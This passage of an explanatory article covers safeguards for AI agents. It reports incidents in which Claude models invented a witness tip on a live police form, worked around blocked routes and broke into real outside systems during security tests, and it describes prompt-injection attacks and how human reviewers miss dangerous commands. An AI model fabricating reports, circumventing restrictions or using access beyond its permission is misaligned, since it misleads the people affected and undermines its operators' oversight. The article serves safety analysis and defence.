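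Anthropic had forbidden the model to sign in anywhere, open an account, buy anything, give personal details or send anything destructive. It acknowledged that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions." The model may not have broken any of these rules as literally written, and it appears to have left the contact fields empty to follow the one about personal details. A false tip could be destructive, because it could waste detectives' time or direct them towards an innocent person, but a model that took "destructive" to mean deleting files would not have counted it. A list of forbidden actions covers only the harms its author thought of, just as a rule against old dates would not have stopped a false earthquake report dated 2025.

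The webpage was genuine, so the input was not at fault as the Survey's email had been. The task was a larger problem because it required made-up activity on real websites, which amounts to sending test data over a live channel. The tsunami centre's tests had the word "TEST" in them somewhere, but nothing in the tip showed the police that it was an example.

According to Anthropic, Claude "appears to have only been producing example content for the task", not trying to mislead anyone. That is plausible, because the same words would have been a reasonable answer on a private copy of the page. But the form was on a live police website, and inventing a witness for it was a poor choice even if the task encouraged it. This incident alone isn't enough to determine how much of the blame belongs to Claude and how much to the task. Anthropic could learn more by running the same task many times on copies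 of such pages, with and without a sentence telling the model that real people read what it submits.

### Why it took 72 days to notice

Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September. The police say they first heard about it nine days later, on 7 October. According to a note on Anthropic's report, it was 8 October, as soon as the technical review was complete. Officers then searched the website's records and found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached investigators, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police did not explain why it went to spam, but a filter probably built for junk messages seems to have been the only check that worked.

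If the tip had got through, a detective could not have called the sender to ask about it. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable" and said unsolved cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators". They also said Anthropic had to strengthen its safeguards.

The Los Angeles Times learned of its false earthquake report within about three minutes, partly because people across the city could tell there had been no earthquake. A message sent through a tip form reaches only one person, who has no reason to suspect that a machine wrote it. The harm formula gives a low figure for such an error because *A* is 1, but a small audience also makes *T* much longer. Often the error can be noticed only if someone reads the operator's own log.

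Anthropic published this case and several others on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). It turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these." This is a broad restriction, and some abilities are hard to test without the real web. It also covers only evaluations, while at least one of the cases came from a researcher's ordinary work. For such work, Anthropic is moving its agents to centrally managed computers with stronger containment.

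The company has also built software that blocked every published case in its tests, but this is only weak evidence that the software would block new ones.

### Agents that keep going when something stops them

Anthropic sorted the October cases into four categories. In one, the model submitted a sensitive form when it should not have. Fortune mentions a second example, in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. In the other three categories, Claude found ways around technical limits or charges that blocked something its task required.

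Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local agencies in the US. Anthropic briefed the White House, notified each agency, and described the real-world impact as minimal. To its knowledge, no customer data was involved.

Anthropic attributes most of the cases to "persistence", in which Claude "works around a restriction instead of stopping" when it can't complete a task as given. Here the input seems to have been accurate. The websites had real restrictions, and the agent treated them as obstacles. The fault therefore lies mainly in the agent's choice, although its operator had left it technically able to act on that choice.

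A fixed program would be unlikely to fail this way. If the Survey's emails had stopped arriving, Quakebot would have written nothing. An agent has a goal, so when one route fails it tries another, which is usually why people use agents. But a broken link and a deliberately blocked page can look much the same to an agent, so it has to infer whether the owner wants to keep visitors out.

In the persistence cases, the agent was apparently trying to do what its user had asked, so a monitor that checked only whether it was still working on the assigned task would have passed most of them. This differs from what Anthropic calls *agentic misalignment*, in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example by protecting another model or steering a human coworker.

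### Break-ins during security tests

More serious cases came from *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model has to retrieve protected data from a practice network. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' real systems during such exercises. According to *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026), the models had been told that the environment was simulated and had no internet access. But a configuration error had connected them to the open internet.

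Anthropic's first search missed some of the relevant transcripts, the records of what a model did in each run. In August it found a fourth incident in them, about seven months after the incident happened in January. It involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. All four incidents happened in tests built by the same outside partner, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Because the four break-ins began with the same kind of configuration error, they are weaker evidence about the models than four unrelated ones would be.

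The input was faulty here because the instructions were wrong about where the agent was. A human security tester with the same instructions would also have attacked whatever the network contained. But the model's decisions may also have been at fault, since it may have encountered signs along the way that the systems were real.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a similar exercise with internet access deliberately switched on, as was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). A misconfigured connection can't explain these runs, so more of the responsibility seems to lie with the agent's choices and with how AISI limited the exercise.

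In both sets of tests, the models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic builds into its released models. This is normal when measuring what a model can do, but it removes one of the checks that would apply in public use.

| | Philadelphia tip | Break-ins disclosed by Anthropic | AISI test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Make up and perform tasks on random webpages | Retrieve protected data from a practice network | Retrieve protected data from a practice network |
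| Input | A genuine police webpage | False statement that there was no internet access | A simulated network, with the real internet also available |
| Missing check | A block on submitting forms | A test that the environment was really offline | An effective limit on which outside systems the model could affect |
| Detection | After 72 days | After about seven months in the fourth case | AISI published its report on 4 August 2026 |
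| Who was affected | The police, though the tip went to spam | Four outside systems | Real people and organisations |
| What the operator withdrew | Live internet access for internal evaluations | Nothing specific to these tests until October's wider suspension | Internet access as a standard part of such tests |
| Main fault | The task and the agent's choice | The input, and possibly the agent's choice | Probably the agent's choice and the limits on the test |

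Other developers have had similar incidents. In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its models, according to Fortune. At about the time of the Philadelphia tip, OpenAI's agents allegedly accessed the systems of Hugging Face, an AI start-up, without permission during a cybersecurity test, according to ABC News. According to Bot Mutiny, Google's Gemini got into the websites of three real companies during a test in May, and Google disclosed this only after the Wall Street Journal approached it. Google says the model stopped each time.

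### What the published rates measure

The few published figures on how often agents do such things differ by a factor of thousands.

| What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| AISI runs with actions that went beyond the test and affected outsiders | 9 of 43, or about 1 in 5 |
| Runs in Anthropic's July review with unauthorised access to real systems | 6 of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500 |
| Responses in which Anthropic's monitoring found a model getting around a restriction | Fewer than 1 in 10,000 |
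| Responses in which the same monitoring found clear dishonesty | Fewer than 1 in 500,000 |

The first two rates come from broadly similar exercises, yet one is almost 5,000 times the other. Sampling error can't explain much of that gap, because with nine cases in 43 runs, the true rate for AISI's test could plausibly be between 11% and 35%, if the runs were independent. Differences in the models and the exact tasks may explain some of it.

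The denominator probably accounts for more of the difference. AISI had switched on the internet for its tests. Anthropic counted 141,006 runs in which Claude *could* have obtained internet access, and a model can't break into an outside company from a run that has no connection. If, for example, only 600 of those runs were connected, the six bad runs would be 1 in 100 rather than 1 in 23,500. An operator whose agent will be online all day needs the rate among connected runs.

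After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. Software first looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those. The search found the four known incidents and no others as severe.

This is good evidence that such break-ins were not common in Anthropic's tests, but the search may have missed some. A search that catches only half of all incidents would still find four out of four about once in 16 tries. The reviewer was also a Claude model, and models tend to overlook the mistakes they would make themselves. The search also didn't establish how often milder incidents happen. Anthropic published it on 9 September and discovered the July tip 19 days later. The tip may have been outside the search or not severe enough to count. Either way, a clean result for break-ins didn't rule out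 false statements to the police.

The last two rates in the table come from *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Mythos Preview. They are rates per response, and an agent may need hundreds of responses for one task, so a low rate can still produce many cases across a product's users. If the rate were exactly 1 in 10,000, the agent would get around a restriction at least once in about 2% of tasks with 200 responses. If 10 million people each gave an agent one such task daily, that would be almost 200,000 tasks a day. The real number could be far lower, because "fewer than" sets only an upper limit, and many of the cases may have been trivial.

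The same summary shows how much a rate depends on the test. In coding exercises where the testers supplied the start of the model's response, Mythos Preview took destructive actions 18% to 25% of the time, compared with 40% to 48% for the earlier Opus 4.6. Such a test produces enough failures to compare two models, but it doesn't measure how often either would do damage in ordinary use.

### Which cases become public

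Most of the cases described here come from Anthropic, because it searched its records and published what it found. This is not evidence that its agents behave worse than those of other developers, since a developer that kept no transcripts, or never searched them, would have nothing to disclose.

Recipients can't be relied on to catch errors that no one checked for before release. The Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records for 81 days and learned about it only from its sender. Other organisations may well have forms and emails from agents without knowing it. Bot Mutiny reports that Conrad Stosz of Transluce, which works on AI oversight, said it was encouraging that Anthropic had come forward, but that the disclosure showed the need for "independent, credible, third-party verification".

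Publicity can also make AI agents look less reliable than they are, because people rarely report that an agent filled in a form correctly. A false murder tip makes a better story than a wrong delivery address, so the published cases are likely to be stranger and more alarming than the typical error. Even a complete list of them would not give an error rate, because the number of correct actions is mostly unknown.

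These cases also come mostly from tests, and it isn't clear whether ordinary use is safer. A released product has safeguards that the security tests switched off, and its user may notice when something goes wrong. But the user has connected the agent to a real email account and real passwords, and no researcher reads the transcripts afterwards. The Philadelphia tip is probably the case most relevant to ordinary use, because it involved only a form that anyone with a browser could submit, and no break-in.

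## Applying these safeguards to AI agents

If an operator's prompt tells an AI agent not to email more than ten people, the model may misread the instruction or work around it. Email software that rejects an eleventh recipient enforces the limit whatever the model does. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's technology regulator, therefore recommends limits in software over limits in a prompt, especially for risky actions. Most safeguards for news, alert and trading systems carry over to agents if software enforces them, but all of them have new weaknesses.

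| Safeguard | What it becomes for an agent | Example | What weakens it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input checks | Checking who wrote each piece of text, as well as its dates and values | The agent may read the total on an invoice but not obey a sentence in it about new bank details | Someone writes the input to pass the checks |
| Agreement of sources | Confirming a claim with someone the sender can't influence | Staff phone a supplier on the number in its contract | An attacker posts the same claim in several places |
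| Output limits | Caps on recipients, spending and websites | Ten emails an hour, £200 a day, forms only on listed sites | The agent finds a route without a cap, or writes something harmful within the caps |
| Staged release | New permissions one at a time, and small first batches of bulk messages | A month of drafts, then emails to colleagues, then emails to customers | Rare actions may not come up in the early stages |
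| Stop control | Cancelling the agent's logins, payment access and scheduled tasks | One command that anyone on duty can use | Work already handed to other programs continues |
| Correction | A log of every action, and a contact address in every message | The operator writes to everyone named in the log | Recipients may not know that an agent wrote to them |

### Actions that nobody listed in advance

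Because an agent chooses its own actions, any list of forbidden actions will have gaps. For example, Anthropic's list for the agent that sent the false tip to the Philadelphia police did not mention submitting forms.

A list of permitted actions is safer because it blocks anything its author didn't think of. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends giving an agent only the access its task requires and, where possible, a strict list of network addresses it may reach. The agencies use "super intelligence" to mean roughly what others call advanced AI. Such a list would have kept the agent away from the police form, but it would also have ruled out the test, which needed randomly selected webpages.

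A list of approved destinations doesn't control what the agent writes. An agent with permission to email customers can promise them refunds that the company doesn't offer. The operator can have ordinary software insert prices, dates and refund terms from a database, and leave only the surrounding text to the model. But the more of the message the operator sets in advance, the less reason there is to use an agent instead of a template.

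A clean record is also weaker evidence for an agent, because an agent takes many kinds of action. After 3,000 emails without an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate for emails is about 1 in 1,000, but that bound does not apply to other actions, such as submitting forms. Operators should keep a separate record for each kind of action and add new kinds gradually. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced programming agents in October 2025 for its own staff only, on low-risk systems and without connections to external tools. IMDA reports that GovTech began preparing wider access, with central logging and a list of approved tools, while that first phase was running.

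### Input written to mislead an agent

Comparing dates would have caught the false earthquake email of 2017, but someone who wants to mislead an agent will use today's date. Agents are especially exposed because a language model receives both data and instructions as text. In *prompt injection*, an attacker hides instructions in an email, webpage or file that the agent will read.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and agencies in the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, gives the example of a phishing email that leads an agent to download malware. In a test that IMDA describes, researchers had an agent examine a chatbot they had set up to give harmful instructions. The agent sometimes followed the chatbot's instructions to open web addresses.

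An attacker can also post the same claim on several websites to fool an agent that looks for confirmation. If the agent counted each page as a separate source, it would make the same mistake as investors who thought several reports of the tariff pause were independent.

Newer models resist prompt injection fairly well. In July 2026, the testing company Trajectory Labs tried 72 attacks ten times each on programming agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that none of the 720 attempts worked against three Claude models while an automated check reviewed their actions. With a similar check, 5.83% worked against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI has since updated its check. Anthropic commissioned the test, and the attacks were designed against an older Claude model, so attacks adapted to the current models might work more often.

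Without the check, attacks on the newest Claude models succeeded 0.09% of the time on average. That rate would be low for accidental errors, but an attacker can keep trying. If attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 1,000 emails has a 59% chance of at least one success, and can then reuse the email that worked. The chance that an item is wrong may therefore rise suddenly, and an error rate from last month's trial is a poor guide to it.

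Operators can limit the damage a successful attack does. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company, does not give its payroll agent access to employees' salaries or bank details, according to IMDA. An attacker who took over the agent therefore could not make it reveal them. A director also sets a maximum total before each month's payments, and separate hardware blocks anything above it.

Guidance on attacks against AI agents is still developing. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft catalogue of these attacks and the defences against them, which is open for comment until 18 December.

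### Agents that try another route

At Anthropic, Claude tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after failing to upload it to an internal drive. An automated check blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision. The original upload was harmless, and the danger arose only when Claude looked for an alternative.

Output limits are less effective when an agent can switch channels. If software caps the agent's emails but not its social media posts, the agent may post a message it can't email. The cap should therefore count everyone a message reaches, through any channel.

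Checks that miss a small share of dangerous actions also become less reliable when an agent tries repeatedly. In one experiment, Anthropic's check blocked 89% of dangerous commands. If an agent tried three dangerous routes and the misses were independent, at least one would get through about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³). Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, goes back to asking the user for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. That is reasonable for most programming, since Anthropic says Claude usually responds to a block by finding a safer way or asking. For payments and public messages, pausing the agent after the first block would be better.

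The block should also state that the action is forbidden, so that the agent doesn't take it for a technical fault.

### Stopping an agent and repairing what it did

An agent may not follow an instruction to stop, so a dependable stop control cancels its logins and payment access. It also stops the agent's unsent messages, scheduled tasks and any other agents it has started. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to prepare ways to block or terminate an agent quickly, and to verify that it is contained before restarting it.

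Stopping an agent can leave a task half done. If it stops after cancelling a customer's old flight but before booking the new one, the customer has no flight. The log should therefore list unfinished tasks so that a person can complete or reverse them.

The log also has to identify everyone the agent contacted, because the operator can't work that out from a subscriber list. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend a channel through which affected outsiders can report an incident. Outsiders can use it only if the agent's messages include the operator's name and address, which the Philadelphia tip did not. It is less clear who should then make the correction, and NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) lists the responsibilities of developers, operators and users among the subjects that need more work.

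### Whether people read what they approve

The argument for having a person approve every public action is that an agent's error would then reach the public only if that person also missed it. Anyone who read the false homicide tip would have known within seconds that the agent had not witnessed anything. ASD (2026) recommended in August that people review, approve and monitor agents' actions. IMDA's examples of actions that should need approval include sending communications, making payments and permanently deleting data.

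People who get many permission requests stop reading them. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97% of these requests. Most are probably harmless, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. To measure carelessness directly, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers and replace one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Testers rejected the command only 13.6% of the time, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

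Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands. The published figures can be broken down further:

| | Software blocked it | Software missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Adding a tester's review to the software would have cut the missed commands only from 116 to 110. If testers had done as well on those 116 as on the rest, they would have caught about 17 instead of six. People and software therefore seem to have missed some of the same commands, so a person is a weaker backup than one would expect from the overall catch rates.

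Anthropic benefits if users accept fewer interruptions, and the testers had no stake in the practice code. Computer commands are also harder to read than emails. People may do much better when checking a message to a customer, but we can't tell from this experiment.

Asking for approval less often would help, but not enough, because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. What the agent asks may matter more than how often it asks. When Claude presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39% of the time. Many who reject it probably just want something different, but they are at least reading the plan.

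People also switch permission requests off when they get too many. By Anthropic's count, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips them. One engineer in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* found a better compromise: he lets the agent write code without asking him, but he reads each comment it makes on other teams' code on his behalf before it goes out.

IMDA suggests tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's actions, and how quickly they respond. Planting an occasional bad request, as Anthropic did, tests reviewers more directly. There is strong evidence so far against asking a person to approve every step, but much less evidence about asking for approval once, before a message goes to the public.

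### Which actions need approval

The joint guidance published by ASD tells organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" before efficiency, according to the AI company TinyFish. Reversibility is a good place to start, because the loss from an error depends largely on how easily someone can undo the action. The number of people the action reaches multiplies that loss. When an agent makes a statement or commitment in someone's name, a mistake can also harm that person, who is often best able to spot it.

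An operator can give an agent's action one point if it is hard to undo, one if it reaches more than, say, 20 people, and one if it involves speaking for someone. With no points, the action runs freely. With one, it waits for a set time so that someone can cancel it, and with two or three, it needs approval.

| Action | Hard to undo | Over 20 people | Speaks for someone | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
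| Draft a reply | No | No | No | Run freely |
| Update a page that 200 colleagues use | No | Yes | No | Delay |
| Email one guest a new meeting time | No | No | Yes | Delay |
| Order a refundable item | No | No | Yes | Delay |
| Buy a non-refundable flight | Yes | No | Yes | Approval |
| Send the police a tip | Yes | No | Yes | Approval |
| Post on a company's public account | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approval |

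An anonymous tip counts as speaking for someone because the police will assume a witness wrote it. A public post counts as hard to undo because people can copy it before the operator deletes it.

A delayed action goes ahead unless the user cancels it, while an action that requires approval doesn't go ahead until the user approves it. A delay therefore suits actions whose errors are easy to fix, and it works only if someone is available to cancel. An agent that works all night with ten-minute delays could send 40 emails before its user wakes up, so the delay should count down only during the user's working hours.

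IMDA recommends refusing by default when an action needs approval and no approver is available. According to Anthropic, Claude Code now does this in some unattended runs, unless the user has already permitted the action.

The point system is too crude for some actions. Deleting a company's only copy of its customer records scores one point but needs more than a delay. An operator should require approval for any action that could do serious harm, whatever its score, and bar the agent from some actions entirely.

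Dayos, a company that automates office work, sorts computer support requests by how serious an error would be, whether someone could reverse it, and whether human review is practical. According to IMDA, Dayos's agent handles 60% of requests without an engineer, needs an engineer's approval for 30%, and may not act on the remaining 10%, such as security changes. The first group includes requests for access, which Dayos treats as fully reversible even though withdrawing someone's access doesn't undo what they have already read.

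### One false recall notice

In this invented example, a retailer's agent reads recall messages from suppliers, stops sales of the recalled product and emails everyone who bought it. An attacker takes over a kettle maker's account and sends the agent a false warning that the kettle can catch fire, with the address of a supposed refund website that steals card details.

The retailer has sold one of these kettles to each of 40,000 customers, and the agent sends 400 emails a minute. This example assumes that 2% of recipients enter their card details and lose £150 each, and that 10% return a working kettle, with each return costing the retailer £25. If nothing stops the agent, customers lose £120,000 to fraud and the retailer loses £100,000 on returns. The table shows the effect of each safeguard on its own.

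| Safeguard | Effect on the false message | Customers who get it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The agent emails everyone | 40,000 | £220,000 |
| Check of date, identifier and product code | It passes | 40,000 | £220,000 |
| Links only to the retailer's own site | The notice goes out without the fake address | 40,000 | £100,000 |
| Web search for a second source | The agent finds copies that the attacker posted | 40,000 | £220,000 |
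| Call to the number in the supplier's contract | The supplier denies the recall | 0 | £0 |
| Cap of 5,000 people per notice without approval | The agent stops and asks | 5,000 | £27,500 |
| First batch of 400 customers, with a copy to the supplier's safety manager | The manager objects | 400 | £2,200 |
| Stop command at 9:45 | The remaining emails stay unsent | 18,000 | £99,000 |
| Stop command, then a correction that prevents 30% of the loss | Some customers read it in time | 18,000 | About £69,000 |

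The check of date, identifier and product code doesn't catch the false notice because the attacker copied a genuine recall. The rule about links still removes more than half the loss, even if nobody realizes the notice is false. It costs almost nothing, so the retailer should apply it to every notice.

The cap works only if it covers every channel. If it covered only email, the agent might respond to the block by posting the notice on the retailer's social media account. The small first batch helps only if it includes someone who can recognize a false recall. Customers can't, so 400 of them might all believe it, but the safety manager would know at once that it was false. The copy has to go to an address that the attacker doesn't control.

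The notice needs approval for the reasons above, but approval alone might not help, because the manager would see a draft that matches the supplier's message and looks like every earlier recall. The approval screen should require the name of the person at the supplier who confirmed the recall by phone, so that the manager has to make the call.

Waiting for the call delays the warning if the recall is real. Suppose the call takes 20 minutes, the fault would injure one owner in 10,000 each week, and preventing an injury is worth £50,000. The delay would then cost about £400, plus £10 for the manager's time. With the fake link already removed, a false notice would cost £100,000, and a call might catch nine in ten false messages. Calling first is better if more than about 1 in 220 recall messages are false.

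The retailer would need about 660 genuine messages in a row to be reasonably sure that the rate was lower, and one successful attack could make that record irrelevant, so it should make the call. Meanwhile, the agent can stop sales at 9:00 without asking anyone. If the shop sells 12 kettles an hour at a profit of £8 each, a needless 20-minute stop costs £32, and staff can restart sales immediately.

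A faster danger can justify sending the notice without waiting for a check. If contaminated baby food harmed one child in 1,000 each day, a 20-minute wait across 40,000 families would cost about £28,000. The agent should then send the notice at once unless more than about one in four such messages were false, and a person should call the supplier while the emails are going out.
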